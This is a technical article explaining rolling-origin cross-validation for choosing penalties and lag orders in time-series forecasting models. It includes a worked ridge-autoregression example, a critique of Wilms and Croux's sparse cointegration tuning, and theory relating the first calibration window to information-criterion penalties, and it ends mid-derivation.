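# Rolling-origin cross-validation for tuning time-series forecasting models

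## How a forecasting model is tuned on data in time order

Rolling-origin cross-validation is a procedure for choosing the settings of a forecasting model. A forecaster fits each candidate version of the model to the early part of a time series (a set of observations in date order) and forecasts the next observation. The forecaster then adds that observation to the data, refits each version, and repeats this to the end of the series. Each forecast uses only observations from before the date it predicts, and the forecaster keeps the version with the most accurate forecasts. Economists use this method to tune models of inflation and interest rates, epidemiologists use it for models of weekly case counts, and engineers use it for models of electricity demand.

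A tuning parameter, which machine-learning researchers usually call a hyperparameter, is a number the forecaster must set before fitting a model, whereas the model's ordinary parameters, its coefficients, are estimated during fitting. The most important tuning parameter here is the strength of a penalty, written λ. The forecaster lists candidate values, called the grid, and then needs a rule for using the data to choose one.

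### Autoregressions and their penalties

An autoregression is a model that forecasts a series from its own recent past. In the simplest version, the next value is a multiple of the current one plus an error, y(t+1) = φy(t) + error, where the coefficient φ measures how much of the current value carries over to the next. Larger models use several past values, called lags. The number of lags is the order of the autoregression, which is also a tuning parameter.

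An autoregression can be fitted as an ordinary regression once the series is arranged as a table. Each row holds a run of consecutive observations, with the earlier ones as predictors and the last as the target, and the next row starts one time step later. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes this layout for readers who come from machine learning. For an autoregression of order one, the eight observations 4, 2, 2, −1, 1, 2, 1, −1 give seven rows, (4, 2), (2, 2), (2, −1) and so on down to (1, −1). Least squares then finds the coefficient φ that minimizes the sum of squared errors over those rows.

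A vector autoregression does the same for several series at once. Each series gets its own equation, which contains the lags of all the series, so last quarter's interest rate can help forecast this quarter's inflation and vice versa. With 20 series and four lags, each equation has 80 slope coefficients and the whole model has 1,600. Twenty years of quarterly data supply only 76 usable rows per equation, because the first four quarters lack a complete set of lags. With fewer rows than coefficients, least squares has no unique solution.

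The usual remedy is to minimise the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, which is λ times a measure of how large the coefficients are. Ridge regression measures size by the sum of the squared coefficients, and the lasso by the sum of their absolute values. Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019) compare the two in *lassopack*, a guide to their programs for the statistics package Stata. At λ = 0 both are plain least squares, and as λ grows both pull the coefficients towards zero. The lasso sets some of them to exactly zero, which drops those predictors from the model. Ridge keeps every predictor, and it has an explicit solution even when there are more coefficients than rows. Both penalties depend on the units of the predictors, so forecasters commonly rescale the predictors to equal variance first.

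For a model with one coefficient φ, let c be the sum of the products y(s−1)y(s) over the rows, and d the sum of the squares y(s−1)². Least squares gives φ = c/d, and ridge gives φ = c/(d + λ). The lasso moves c towards zero by λ/2, stopping at zero, and then divides by d. For the eight observations above, c is 12 and d is 31, so least squares gives φ = 0.387. At λ = 24, ridge gives 12/55 = 0.218, and the lasso gives exactly zero because λ/2 equals c.

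Ahrens and colleagues use the bias-variance trade-off to explain why a coefficient smaller than the best-fitting one can predict better. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of irreducible noise, the model's squared bias, and the variance that comes from estimating coefficients on a limited sample. Shrinking the coefficients adds some bias but reduces variance, which usually lowers the expected error when there are many coefficients and little data. The best amount of shrinkage depends on the series, so λ needs tuning.

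### Why in-sample fit cannot choose λ

In-sample fit measures how closely a model matches the observations used to estimate its coefficients. It is useless for choosing λ because least squares minimises in-sample error by definition, so on any series, moving λ away from zero can only raise that error or leave it unchanged. On the eight observations, the mean squared in-sample error is 1.622 at λ = 0 and 1.748 at λ = 24. A forecaster who picks the λ with the smallest in-sample error therefore never has a reason to choose any value other than λ = 0.

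The same problem arises with any setting that makes a model more flexible. SAS's *Using information criteria to select forecasting model (Part 1)* (2016) gives an example with four weeks of sales. A constant forecast of 5.5 units a week has an error of 18% on those weeks. A straight line reduces the error to 15%, a quadratic to 8%, and a cubic to zero. A cubic has four coefficients, enough to fit any four points exactly, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it will forecast week five well.

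Forecast error is sometimes only slightly larger than in-sample error. In R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016), the statistician Rob Hyndman fitted a random walk with drift, whose only coefficient is the average step, to the Dow Jones index. The root mean squared error was 22.50 in-sample and 22.68 when Hyndman re-estimated the drift at every date and forecast only the next value, a difference of under 1%. The risk of over-fitting is small when one coefficient is estimated from a long series, and much larger for a vector autoregression equation with 80 coefficients.

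One solution is to correct the in-sample fit for the number of coefficients. The best known correction, Akaike's information criterion, adds a penalty for each coefficient. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a proof that, for time-series models, minimising the criterion is equivalent in long samples to minimising the squared error of one-step forecasts. They also note that it cannot be used to compare models from families that compute their likelihoods differently, and that the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity in complex machine-learning models.

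The alternative is to forecast data that the model has not yet seen and measure the errors. *Sliding simulation*, a forecasting method that does this, selects among competing models by their out-of-sample accuracy, separately for each distance into the future. On a subsample of 111 series from the M-Competition, a well-known forecasting contest, it beat the contest's best method by a large margin.

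### From k-fold cross-validation to a rolling origin

Outside forecasting, the standard way to score a model on unseen data is k-fold cross-validation. The analyst splits the data, usually at random, into k folds of roughly equal size, with k usually between 5 and 10. For each λ, the analyst fits the model on all the folds but one, predicts the observations in the fold left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The score of that λ is the average squared prediction error, and the analyst chooses the λ with the lowest score. If k equals the number of observations, the procedure is called leave-one-out cross-validation. K-fold cross-validation uses data efficiently because every observation serves for both fitting and scoring. However, it ignores dates, so a model may be fitted to data from 2020 and used to predict 2015, which does harm with some series but not others.

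Rolling-origin cross-validation uses only past data to forecast later values. The forecast origin is the last time point whose data a forecast may use. T is the length of the whole sample, and S is the length of the first calibration window, which is the data used for the first fit. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a grid of values for λ, and choose S.
2. Put the forecast origin t at S.
3. For every λ in the grid, fit the model on observations 1 to t, forecast observation t+1, and record the one-step-ahead error, which is the actual y(t+1) minus its forecast.
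4. Move the origin forward by one observation and repeat step 3. Stop after t = T−1, the last origin with an observation left to forecast.
5. For every λ, average the T−S squared errors. The result is its mean squared forecast error, or MSFE.
6. Choose the λ with the smallest MSFE.
7. Refit the model with that λ on all T observations, and use it to forecast observation T+1.

If the forecaster rescales the predictors in step 3, the means and standard deviations, like the coefficients, must come only from observations 1 to t. Ahrens and colleagues apply this rule to all cross-validation, because an average over the full sample would leak information about the observation to be forecast into the fit. Hewamalage and colleagues add that smoothing and removing trends can leak future information in the same way. They warn that such leaks are easy to miss in rolling schemes, where each observation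 is first a target and later part of the training data.

A simpler design, called a fixed origin, splits the series once, fits the model on the first part and scores it on the rest. A single split gives only one one-step-ahead error, and a single multi-step forecast can fall on an unusual stretch of the series. Svetunkov (2025) points out in *Rolling Origin* that one outlier or sudden shift in level may let a poor model beat a better one. Using many origins reduces the effect of such anomalies. SAS's *rob hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016) recommends the rolling scheme for series too short to spare a proper hold-out sample, typically the most recent 20% of the data.

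Tuning this way takes a lot of computation, since a grid of 100 values and 200 origins requires 20,000 fits. The number rises further if the forecaster chooses λ afresh at each date, as a forecaster in real time would. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) takes this approach and scores each candidate at each origin by the mean absolute error of its latest 48 forecasts. Consecutive origins share most of these forecasts, so instead of refitting each candidate 48 times at every origin, the forecaster can run each candidate through the series once, store its errors as the outcomes arrive, and look up the trailing average when choosing λ.

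Hewamalage and colleagues credit Armstrong and Grohman (1972) with one of the first descriptions of the procedure. It has several names, and forecasters commonly cite Tashman's review *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (2000) for the term "rolling origin". Tashman found that researchers had argued about which series and error measures to use but neglected the design of the test itself, which made their studies hard to replicate. For individual series, Tashman recommended rolling the origin, using more than one test period, and recalibrating the model, which means re-estimating its coefficients as new data arrive. The alternative, updating, gives the model new data but leaves its coefficients unchanged.

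Hyndman prefers the name "time-series cross-validation". In a 2011 post on R-bloggers, he acknowledged that time-series specialists would call the procedure evaluation with a rolling origin, but described it as the "natural and obvious analogue to leave-one-out cross-validation". Both methods test on one observation at a time, but the rolling scheme trains only on earlier observations. In the same post, he set the minimum first window at 60 months for a series of drug sales. Hyndman's documentation of the R function tsCV, *Time series cross-validation*, gives the general form of the error for a forecast h steps ahead as e(t+h) = y(t+h) − ŷ(t+h|t), where ŷ(t+h|t) is the forecast of y(t+h) from origin t. With h = 1, this is the one-step-ahead error of step 3. With h above 1, the last usable origin is T−h, and the model that is most accurate one step ahead may not be the most accurate twelve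 steps ahead.

### Expanding and sliding windows

In the procedure above the training sample grows with every step, because each fit uses everything from observation 1 onwards. This is an expanding window. A sliding window keeps a fixed length and drops the oldest observation each time it takes in a new one. (Many authors call it a rolling window, which invites confusion with the rolling origin; the origin rolls in both schemes.) For a series of eight observations, with S = 4, the two schemes use these data:

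| Origin t | Expanding window: fit on | Sliding window of length 4: fit on | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | observation 5 |
| 5 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 | observation 6 |
| 6 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 6 | observation 7 |
| 7 | 1 to 7 | 4 to 7 | observation 8 |

An expanding window uses all the data available at each fit, which keeps the variance of the coefficients down. A sliding window drops the oldest observations, which leaves less data for each fit but helps if the process behind the series has changed and the old observations are now misleading. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, reports that most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially for short series. Hewamalage and colleagues also prefer it for short series, though as a compromise they suggest letting the window expand at first and sliding it once it is long enough. They see the benefit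 of a sliding window mainly in machine-learning autoregressions, which treat old and new rows alike. It makes little difference to methods such as exponential smoothing, which already give the distant past very little weight.

The origin can also move by more than one observation at a time. *Machine Learning and Time-Series Foundation Models for Day-Ahead Electricity Forecasting* (2026), on the power demand of a university building, uses a sliding window of 8,760 hours (365 days) and moves it 24 hours at a time because the task is to forecast the whole of the next day. *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (2026) tunes its COVID-19 models on 12 expanding windows, each with a 12-week block to forecast. Larger steps require fewer model fits but leave fewer results to average over. When Hyndman moved the origin of the drug-sales example by 12 months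 at a time, the errors at individual horizons became much more volatile.

### A worked example

The series is again 4, 2, 2, −1, 1, 2, 1, −1, so T = 8. The model is y(t+1) = φy(t), with the ridge estimate φ = Σy(s−1)y(s) / (Σy(s−1)² + λ), where both sums run over the rows available at the origin. The grid for λ has two values, 0 and 24, and the training window expands.

At origin 4, the forecaster knows the values 4, 2, 2 and −1. The products of consecutive values are 8, 4 and −2, which sum to 10, and the squares of the first three values are 16, 4 and 4, which sum to 24. Without a penalty, φ = 10/24 = 0.417. With λ = 24, the denominator doubles to 48 and φ halves to 0.208. The current value is −1, so the forecasts of observation 5 are −0.417 and −0.208. The actual value is 1, so the errors are 1.417 and 1.208. The forecaster then adds the row (−1, 1) to both sums and repeats the calculation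 at each origin from 5 to 7.

| Origin t | λ | φ | Forecast of y(t+1) | Actual y(t+1) | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 10/24 = 0.417 | −0.417 | 1 | 1.417 | 2.007 |
| 4 | 24 | 10/48 = 0.208 | −0.208 | 1 | 1.208 | 1.460 |
| 5 | 0 | 9/25 = 0.360 | 0.360 | 2 | 1.640 | 2.690 |
| 5 | 24 | 9/49 = 0.184 | 0.184 | 2 | 1.816 | 3.299 |
| 6 | 0 | 11/26 = 0.423 | 0.846 | 1 | 0.154 | 0.024 |
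| 6 | 24 | 11/50 = 0.220 | 0.440 | 1 | 0.560 | 0.314 |
| 7 | 0 | 13/30 = 0.433 | 0.433 | −1 | −1.433 | 2.054 |
| 7 | 24 | 13/54 = 0.241 | 0.241 | −1 | −1.241 | 1.539 |

The penalty helps at origins 4 and 7 because the series changes sign between observations 4 and 5 and between 7 and 8. A forecast that carries the current value forward then has the wrong sign, so a forecast closer to zero has a smaller error. The penalty hurts at origins 5 and 6 because the series keeps the same sign at the next observation, and the larger φ gives a closer forecast.

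Whether λ = 24 wins overall therefore depends on which origins count. The forecaster decides that by choosing S.

| First calibration window | Scored origins | MSFE at λ = 0 | MSFE at λ = 24 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6.775/4 = 1.694 | 6.612/4 = 1.653 | λ = 24 |
| S = 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 4.768/3 = 1.589 | 5.152/3 = 1.717 | λ = 0 |

The two rows use the same series, model, grid and individual forecasts, and differ only in the first calibration window. Setting S = 5 drops the error at origin 4, one of the two origins where shrinkage reduced the error, so the choice changes from λ = 24 to λ = 0. Refitted on all eight observations, the model with λ = 24 has φ = 0.218 and forecasts −0.218 for observation 9. With λ = 0 it has φ = 0.387 and forecasts −0.387.

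Three or four errors are very few, and the margin at S = 4 is only 0.041. With hundreds of origins, losing one would seldom matter unless the early errors were unusually large, which can happen because the earliest fits use the least data.

The result changes again with a sliding window of four observations, which gives each fit three rows. The unpenalised φ moves from 0.417 to 0.111, −0.167 and then 0.500 as the window slides. With estimates this erratic, the penalty helps. Over origins 4 to 7, the MSFE is 2.401 at λ = 0 and 1.922 at λ = 24, and λ = 24 still has the lower MSFE if scoring starts at origin 5. Both figures are worse than with the expanding window, so dropping the early observations made the forecasts on this series less accurate at either value of λ.

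## Choosing penalties for 24 industrial production series

Wilms and Croux (2015), in *Sparse cointegration*, apply the procedure from the worked example above to a model with hundreds of coefficients. They forecast 24 monthly series of US industrial production, using Federal Reserve data from January 1972 to January 2014 (505 months). Some series cover one industry, such as paper or motor vehicles, and others are broad totals, such as durable manufacturing. They choose two of the model's three penalties by rolling-origin cross-validation and describe the steps in a short appendix.

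### The model and what it has to estimate

None of the 24 series returns to a fixed level, but their month-to-month changes are stationary (their mean, variance and autocorrelations stay the same over time). A group of such series is cointegrated if some weighted sum of them is stationary. For example, one-year and ten-year interest rates both drift over the decades, but economic theory implies that the gap between them keeps returning to roughly the same size, so the weights 1 and −1 give a stationary series.

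An error-correction model uses that gap to forecast. With one cointegrating relation and one lag, it is

Δy(t) = ΓΔy(t−1) + αβ′y(t−1) + ε(t),

where y(t) is the list of 24 values in month t and Δy(t) is their change since the month before. The vector β holds the weights of the long-run relation, so β′y(t−1) is a single number, last month's gap. The vector α holds one adjustment speed for each series. If the gap is 5 and a series has a speed of −0.2, the model takes 1 off that series' forecast change. Γ is a 24-by-24 matrix of short-run effects, and ε(t) is the error. Wilms and Croux also add an intercept for each series, because some of the series trend.

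A forecaster could use only the changes instead of the levels. Smeekes and Wijler (2019), in *High-Dimensional Forecasting in the Presence of Unit Roots and Cointegration*, point out that this discards the information in the long-run relations, and they describe the evidence on whether it harms forecasts as mixed.

The model has 947 free parameters: 576 entries in Γ, 47 free numbers in α and β together, 24 intercepts, and 300 distinct entries in the covariance matrix of the errors. Wilms and Croux fit it to 48 months of data at a time, which is only 1,152 observations across the 24 series. The standard estimator, Johansen's maximum likelihood method, has no penalty to reduce the variance of so many estimates.

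Wilms and Croux therefore add three penalties to the likelihood. A lasso penalty with strength λ1 applies to β and can remove series from the long-run relation. A ridge penalty with strength λ2 applies to Γ; they prefer ridge there because it takes less computation and they need exact zeros only in β. A second lasso penalty, with strength λ3, applies to the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix. They choose λ3 by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each coefficient more heavily than Akaike's criterion does in long samples, and choose λ1 and λ2 by cross-validation.

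The algorithm estimates Γ with α, β and the covariance matrix fixed, then α and β with the rest fixed, then the covariance matrix. It repeats this cycle until the estimated long-run relation stops changing.

The industrial production results come from the 2015 version of the work. The abstract of the journal version, Wilms and Croux (2016), *Forecasting using sparse cointegration*, instead describes applications to interest-rate growth and consumption growth. According to Smeekes and Wijler, the penalty on the short-run effects also changed from ridge to lasso.

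### The tuning recipe line by line

The appendix begins with the response, z(t), which is the quantity the candidates have to forecast. When Wilms and Croux tune λ2, the response is

z(t) = Δy(t) − αβ′y(t−1),

the part of this month's change that the long-run relation leaves unexplained. When they tune λ1, it is z(t) = Δy(t) − ΓΔy(t−1), the part that the short-run effects leave unexplained. The reason is the block-by-block algorithm. With the other blocks held fixed, each step becomes a penalised regression with its own penalty, so they can tune the two penalties one at a time instead of searching over every pair.

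Wilms and Croux fit every candidate in the grid on an expanding window, starting at an origin S chosen so that the first calibration sample contains 80% of the data. With all 505 months, S would be 404 (August 2005), and the errors would come from the remaining 101 months, which include the 2008–09 recession.

Wilms and Croux give no reason for choosing 80%, though the share determines how many forecasts are available for comparing the candidate penalties. In *Macroeconomic forecasting using penalized regression methods*, Smeekes and Wijler (2018) put two-thirds of the sample in the first window. They fit the model once on those observations for each of 100 values of λ, then score it on the last third without refitting. This takes far less computation, but it measures how well coefficients forecast as they become out of date, whereas Wilms and Croux always forecast with coefficients estimated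 up to the month before. The R package *sparsecoint* (2022), which builds on the code released with the 2016 article, also uses 80% by default. Its main function, *SparseCointegration_Lasso* (2022), sets the cross-validation cutoff to 0.8.

Each origin gives 24 one-step-ahead errors, one for each series. The last line of the recipe combines them:

MSFE(λ) = 1/(T−S) · 1/q · Σₜ Σᵢ ( eᵢ(t+1) / σᵢ )²

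The index t runs over the origins from S to T−1, i runs over the q = 24 series, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of response series i. On the full sample, each candidate's score would be the average of 101 × 24 = 2,424 squared errors.

Dividing by σᵢ matters because the series differ so much in size. In the final forecasts of the sparse model, the mean absolute error is 4.40 for motor vehicles and 1.14 for computers and electronics. Without the division, squared errors for motor vehicles would count roughly 15 times as much as those for computers and electronics, and λ would in effect be tuned for the car industry. Dividing by the standard deviation is one of several ways to prevent this. Since σᵢ is the same for every candidate, the division changes only the weight of each series in the average. Wilms and Croux do not specify whether they compute σᵢ from the calibration sample or from all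 the data.

### Inner tuning and outer evaluation

Wilms and Croux reuse the letter S with a different meaning in their forecast comparison, where S = 48 is the length in months of a sliding window. The window produces 457 one-step-ahead forecasts for each series, from January 1976 to January 2014.

Both loops move an origin through the data. The inner loop compares values of λ, and the outer loop measures the model's accuracy after the forecaster has chosen λ, using months that were not used to choose it. The lowest inner score is a poor measure of accuracy because it is the lowest of many noisy scores and is low partly because of luck.

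| | Inner tuning | Outer evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | choose λ1 and λ2 | measure the accuracy of the tuned model |
| Training data | expanding window, starting at 80% of the data | sliding window of 48 months |
| What the model forecasts | the response z(t+1) | the series y(t+1) |
| Error measure | squared, divided by the series' standard deviation | absolute, unscaled |

In the strict version, the forecaster tunes the penalties again in every outer window. The first outer window is months 1 to 48, so under the 80% rule the first calibration window is 38 months long. The forecaster chooses the penalties using the forecast errors for months 39 to 48, refits the model on all 48 months, and forecasts month 49, which was not used in tuning or fitting.

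An 80% rule therefore leaves about 10 months to score in each window, or 240 errors for each candidate. These provide much less evidence than 240 independent errors would, because the series overlap (durable manufacturing contains motor vehicles, and total manufacturing contains both) and a common shock moves most of them in the same month. Ten months can also be unrepresentative. In the window that ends in December 2008, the scored months start in March, so the forecaster would be choosing penalties for 2009 based almost entirely on a deepening recession.

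Wilms and Croux do not say that they tune this way. However, they re-estimate the model at each time point and describe tuning as part of the estimation algorithm, so each window would naturally have its own penalties. The later software also suggests this, because *SparseCointegration_Lasso* takes the cutoff as an argument in the same call that fits the model. But that software is a rewritten version of later code, so it does not show what they did in 2015.

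Alternatively, Wilms and Croux may have tuned once on the whole sample and reused the result. The forecast for January 1976 would then depend on penalties chosen for their accuracy after August 2005. The outer errors would no longer be strictly out of sample, though the damage would be limited because only two numbers would depend on later data. The same mild objection applies to the single cointegrating relation and the model order of one, which Wilms and Croux report for the whole dataset and appear to use in every window. Johansen's method is given the same values, so neither choice obviously favors one method.

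### Future data inside the response

The inner loop also has a weakness. The response for λ2 contains α and β, which the algorithm estimates in an earlier step, and the appendix includes no step that re-estimates them at each origin. The documentation of *nts.beta* (2022), the R package's function for estimating β, lists the estimates of Γ and α among the function's inputs, next to the cross-validation cutoff. If those estimates come from all the data available to the algorithm, the response at origin t already reflects the months after t, and the one-step-ahead errors are only partly out of sample.

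In the example with eight observations, the four forecasts at λ = 0 had an MSFE of 1.694 when φ was re-estimated at each origin. Using the estimate from all eight observations, φ = 0.387, at every origin lowers the MSFE to 1.625, but it leaks later observations into the forecasts.

A lower score does no harm if it falls equally for every candidate, and at first sight that is what happens, because every value of λ2 has to forecast the same z(t). Some algebra shows why the ranking can still change. Take the simplest case, with no penalties and no restriction on the number of long-run relations. Let Y be the table of monthly changes, X the lagged changes, Z the lagged levels, and G the estimate of Γ from the previous cycle. The algorithm regresses Y − XG on Z. Write P for the operation that turns any column into its fitted values from a regression on Z. The next response is then

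Y − P(Y − XG) = (Y − PY) + PXG.

The last term contains G, so the forecaster scores the new candidates partly on how well they reproduce the previous estimate. This tends to favour penalties close to the one already in use. The penalties and the single long-run relation make the formula more complicated but do not remove this dependence.

The leak is probably small when the algorithm uses 505 months, since α and β together have only 47 free parameters. It is more worrying inside a window of 48 months. Rerunning the whole algorithm at every origin for every pair of penalties would avoid the leak. With ten values for each penalty, ten origins and 457 windows, that would take 457,000 runs of an iterative procedure, so the shortcut is understandable.

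If Wilms and Croux re-estimate everything inside each 48-month window, the leak cannot inflate their reported accuracy, because the month they forecast in the outer loop lies outside the window. The leak may still lead them to choose a worse λ.

### The forecast comparison

Wilms and Croux measure accuracy by the mean absolute forecast error, the average size of the 457 errors, ignoring sign. Over the 24 series, it averages 2.62 for the sparse model and 4.66 for Johansen's method. The sparse model has the lower error on every series except computers and electronics. It is significantly better on 15 series at the 5% level of the Diebold-Mariano test, which checks whether a gap in average forecast loss is larger than chance would explain.

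| Series | Sparse model | Johansen's method | P-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total manufacturing | 1.58 | 1.74 | 0.54 |
| Computers and electronics | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Machinery | 3.25 | 4.61 | 0.04 |
| Primary metals | 4.21 | 9.99 | < 0.01 |
| Apparel and leather | 4.88 | 11.69 | < 0.01 |
| Motor vehicles | 4.40 | 11.51 | < 0.01 |
| Average of all 24 | 2.62 | 4.66 | < 0.01 |

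The gain varies across series. The average is unscaled, unlike the inner score, so the series with the largest errors dominate it. Motor vehicles, apparel and primary metals account for 40% of the total gap. The two methods perform about the same on total manufacturing.

Johansen's method is also a weak benchmark in a window this short. Forty-eight months of levels give 47 monthly changes. The method searches for the combination of the 24 changes that is most closely related to a combination of the 24 lagged levels, but 48 columns with only 47 rows are always linearly dependent. Some combination of changes therefore matches some combination of levels perfectly, so the estimated error variance in that direction is zero and the likelihood has no finite maximum. Including lagged changes and intercepts makes the shortage of observations worse. Wilms and Croux do not discuss this, and the Johansen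 forecasts presumably depend on how the program handles a singular matrix.

Their simulations help explain the gain. With 11 series and 50 observations, they measure the angle between the estimated and the true long-run relation, where zero is perfect. When there is one relation that involves only a few of the series, the average angle is 1.025 for Johansen's method and 0.396 for the lasso. When the true relation is not sparse, the angles are almost the same, 1.005 and 0.384. Shrinkage helps in short samples whether or not the true weights contain zeros, so the forecast gain is not evidence that only a few industries belong in the long-run relation, although the sparse estimate on the full sample keeps six of the 24. With four series and 500 observations, Johansen's method can be more accurate. If the relation is not sparse and adjustment is slow, the angle is 0.026 for Johansen's method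 and 0.073 for the lasso.

The comparison lacks a simpler benchmark, a separate autoregression for each series. Smeekes and Wijler included one when they tested the 2016 version of the sparse method, along with many others, on eight US macroeconomic series. They used sliding windows of 120 months and chose the penalties by time-series cross-validation. At a horizon of one month, the autoregression was not significantly worse than the best method on any of the eight series, and the sparse methods did relatively poorly on the four price series. At 12 months, the sparse error-correction models did well on income, sales and industrial production, but still poorly on prices. A method could therefore beat Johansen's by a wide margin and still forecast little or no better than a model that ignores the other series.

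The comparison provides even less evidence about the tuning. Johansen's method has no penalty to choose, so the gap between 2.62 and 4.66 combines the effect of having penalties with the effect of choosing them well. Any moderate λ may well have beaten Johansen's method. Judging the 80% rule would require running the same sparse model through the same 457 windows with a different first calibration window, or with penalties chosen by an information criterion. Wilms and Croux report no such run.

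## Where to start counting errors when choosing the order of an autoregression

Wilms and Croux gave no reason for starting at 80% of the data, and in the eight-observation example, moving S by one observation reversed the choice of λ. Statisticians have worked out the effect of S most fully for a simpler tuning parameter, the order of an autoregression. The candidates have 1 to K lags, and the forecaster fits each by unpenalized least squares. In this setting S acts as a penalty on extra lags, and a short calculation gives the size of that penalty.

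### Accumulated prediction errors, AIC and BIC

Rissanen (1986), in *Order estimation by accumulated prediction errors*, proposed choosing the order with the smallest total of squared one-step-ahead errors. This is rolling-origin cross-validation with an expanding window and the earliest possible start S, the first date at which least squares has a unique solution for the largest candidate. Rissanen reported that the method, unlike Akaike's criterion, appeared to be consistent. A method is consistent if the probability that it chooses the true order approaches one as the sample grows, assuming a true order exists and is among the candidates.

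Information criteria reach a choice without any forecasting. They have the form

IC(k) = log σ̂²(k) + P·k/T,

where σ̂²(k) is the mean squared in-sample error of the model with k lags, and P is the penalty per coefficient. Akaike's criterion (AIC) sets P = 2. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) sets P = log T, the natural logarithm, which is 6.91 for 1,000 observations. Adding one lag lowers T·log σ̂² by roughly the squared t-statistic of its coefficient, so AIC keeps a lag whose t-statistic exceeds 1.41 in size, and BIC at T = 1,000 requires 2.63. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, point out that AIC therefore works like a significance test at a level of almost 16%, which is very lenient. The corresponding level for BIC at T = 1,000 is about 1%.

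Wei (1992), in *On Predictive Least Squares Principles*, showed that Rissanen's accumulated error is the sum of a term for fit and a term for complexity, and that it is equivalent to BIC in long samples. Ing (2007), in *Accumulated Prediction Errors, Information Criteria and Optimal Forecasting for Autoregressive Time Series*, quotes the most precise form of the result. For a fixed order k, the logarithm of the average accumulated error equals BIC(k) plus a remainder that shrinks faster than (log T)/T.

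### How S becomes a penalty

Suppose the model with k lags is correct, possibly with some coefficients equal to zero, and the forecaster estimates it from t observations. The errors in the estimated coefficients have covariance matrix σ²Γ⁻¹/t, where σ² is the variance of the noise and Γ is the covariance matrix of the k lags. The forecast multiplies these errors by the current lags, which also have covariance matrix Γ, so the two matrices cancel and estimation adds kσ²/t to the noise. The expected squared error at origin t is therefore about σ²(1 + k/t).

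Adding this up over the scored origins gives

σ²(T − S) + kσ²(1/S + 1/(S+1) + … + 1/(T−1)) ≈ σ²(T − S) + kσ² log(T/S).

Each extra coefficient costs about σ² log(T/S) in the total. With δ = S/T for the share of the data in the first calibration window, division by the number of errors, T − S, gives

MSFE(k) ≈ σ² [1 + (k/T) · log(1/δ)/(1−δ)].

To compare this with AIC and BIC, one more step is necessary. In-sample error falls by about σ²/T for every coefficient added, whether or not the model needs it. That fall offsets part of the penalty in an information criterion and leaves a net charge of (P − 1)/T per coefficient. The two charges are equal when

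P = 1 + log(1/δ)/(1−δ).

Ing derives the same penalty, with log(1/δ)/(1−δ) multiplied by the number of regression rows over T, a ratio that approaches one in long samples.

| S/T | S when T = 1,000 | Errors scored | Implied penalty P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 800 | 200 | 2.12 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 2.39 |
| 1/3 | 333 | 667 | 2.65 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 900 | 3.56 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 990 | 5.65 |

The quantity log(1/δ)/(1−δ) is the average of T/t over the scored origins. The final model will use all T observations, but the scored fits use fewer, so their errors overstate how much estimating a coefficient will add to the final model's forecast error. They overstate it by 12% when scoring starts at 80% of the data and by 39% when it starts halfway. When scoring starts at 1% of the data, the added error appears 4.65 times as large as it will be in the final fit. As S approaches T, the penalty falls to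 2, the value for AIC. If S stays fixed while T grows, the penalty grows like log T, which agrees with Wei's result for Rissanen's early start.

S affects the choice of ridge penalty differently. With uncorrelated predictors of variance one, the best λ is kσ² divided by the sum of the squared true coefficients, whatever the number of observations. An early start therefore does not in itself bias the choice towards too much shrinkage, as long as λ is added to a sum of squared errors, as in the ridge estimate φ = c/(d + λ). Some programs instead add the penalty to the average squared error. The best λ then falls in proportion to 1/t, so early origins favour values that are too large for the final fit.

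### When a late start forecasts better

The calculation so far assumed a correct model. Ing instead lets the true process have infinitely many lags, with coefficients that fade as the lag grows, so every candidate is an approximation. A candidate's expected squared error beyond σ² has two parts, kσ²/T for estimating k coefficients and a second part for the lags it omits. Ing calls a selection method asymptotically efficient if, in long samples, its excess error is no larger than that of the best candidate order.

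Whether a start is efficient depends on how quickly the coefficients fade. If they fade exponentially, any fixed share δ below one is efficient. This covers every stationary autoregression with a moving-average term (one in which today's value also depends on yesterday's error), provided the process is invertible, meaning that it has an equivalent autoregressive form. Too heavy a penalty then shortens the chosen order by only a few lags, which loses little accuracy because their coefficients are nearly zero. A share that shrinks slowly, such as δ = 1/log T, is also efficient, but one that shrinks like a power of T is not, because the penalty then grows in proportion to log T, as BIC's does.

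If the coefficients decay only algebraically, so that the error from omitted lags falls like 1/k^β, no fixed share is efficient. Under Ing's formulas, the chosen order is too small by a factor of (P − 1) raised to the power 1/(β + 1). For β = 2, starting the count at 80% of the data gives an order 4% too small and an excess error only 0.1% above the minimum. Starting at 1% gives an order 40% too small and an excess error 33% above the minimum. Ing therefore concludes that accuracy can vary dramatically with δ.

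Ing's remedy is to let δ approach one slowly as the sample grows, for example as 1 − C/(log T)^r with r between 0 and 1/2. This makes the method efficient in both the exponential and the algebraic case. If δ approaches one too fast, the order is chosen from too few errors, or from only one in the extreme case of S = T−1. The theory doesn't determine the best C and r for a given sample size. In Ing's simulations, with samples of 180 to 1,000 observations, the "late" starts are between 43% and 49% of the way through the data.

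### When a late start adds lags that do not belong

A late start has a different disadvantage if the true order is finite. In *On the selection of forecasting models*, Inoue and Kilian (2003; journal version 2006) compared information criteria with selection by simulated out-of-sample forecasts. They showed that, under standard assumptions, selection by simulated forecasts picks an overparameterised model with positive probability, which raises forecast errors in finite samples. The result applies when S is a fixed share of T, and the problem persists as the series gets longer.

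An identity for least squares explains why. When the forecaster adds an observation and refits, the in-sample sum of squares, RSS, rises by slightly less than the squared forecast error for that observation. Adding up these increases gives

total squared forecast error ≈ RSS(T) − RSS(S) + kσ² log(T/S),

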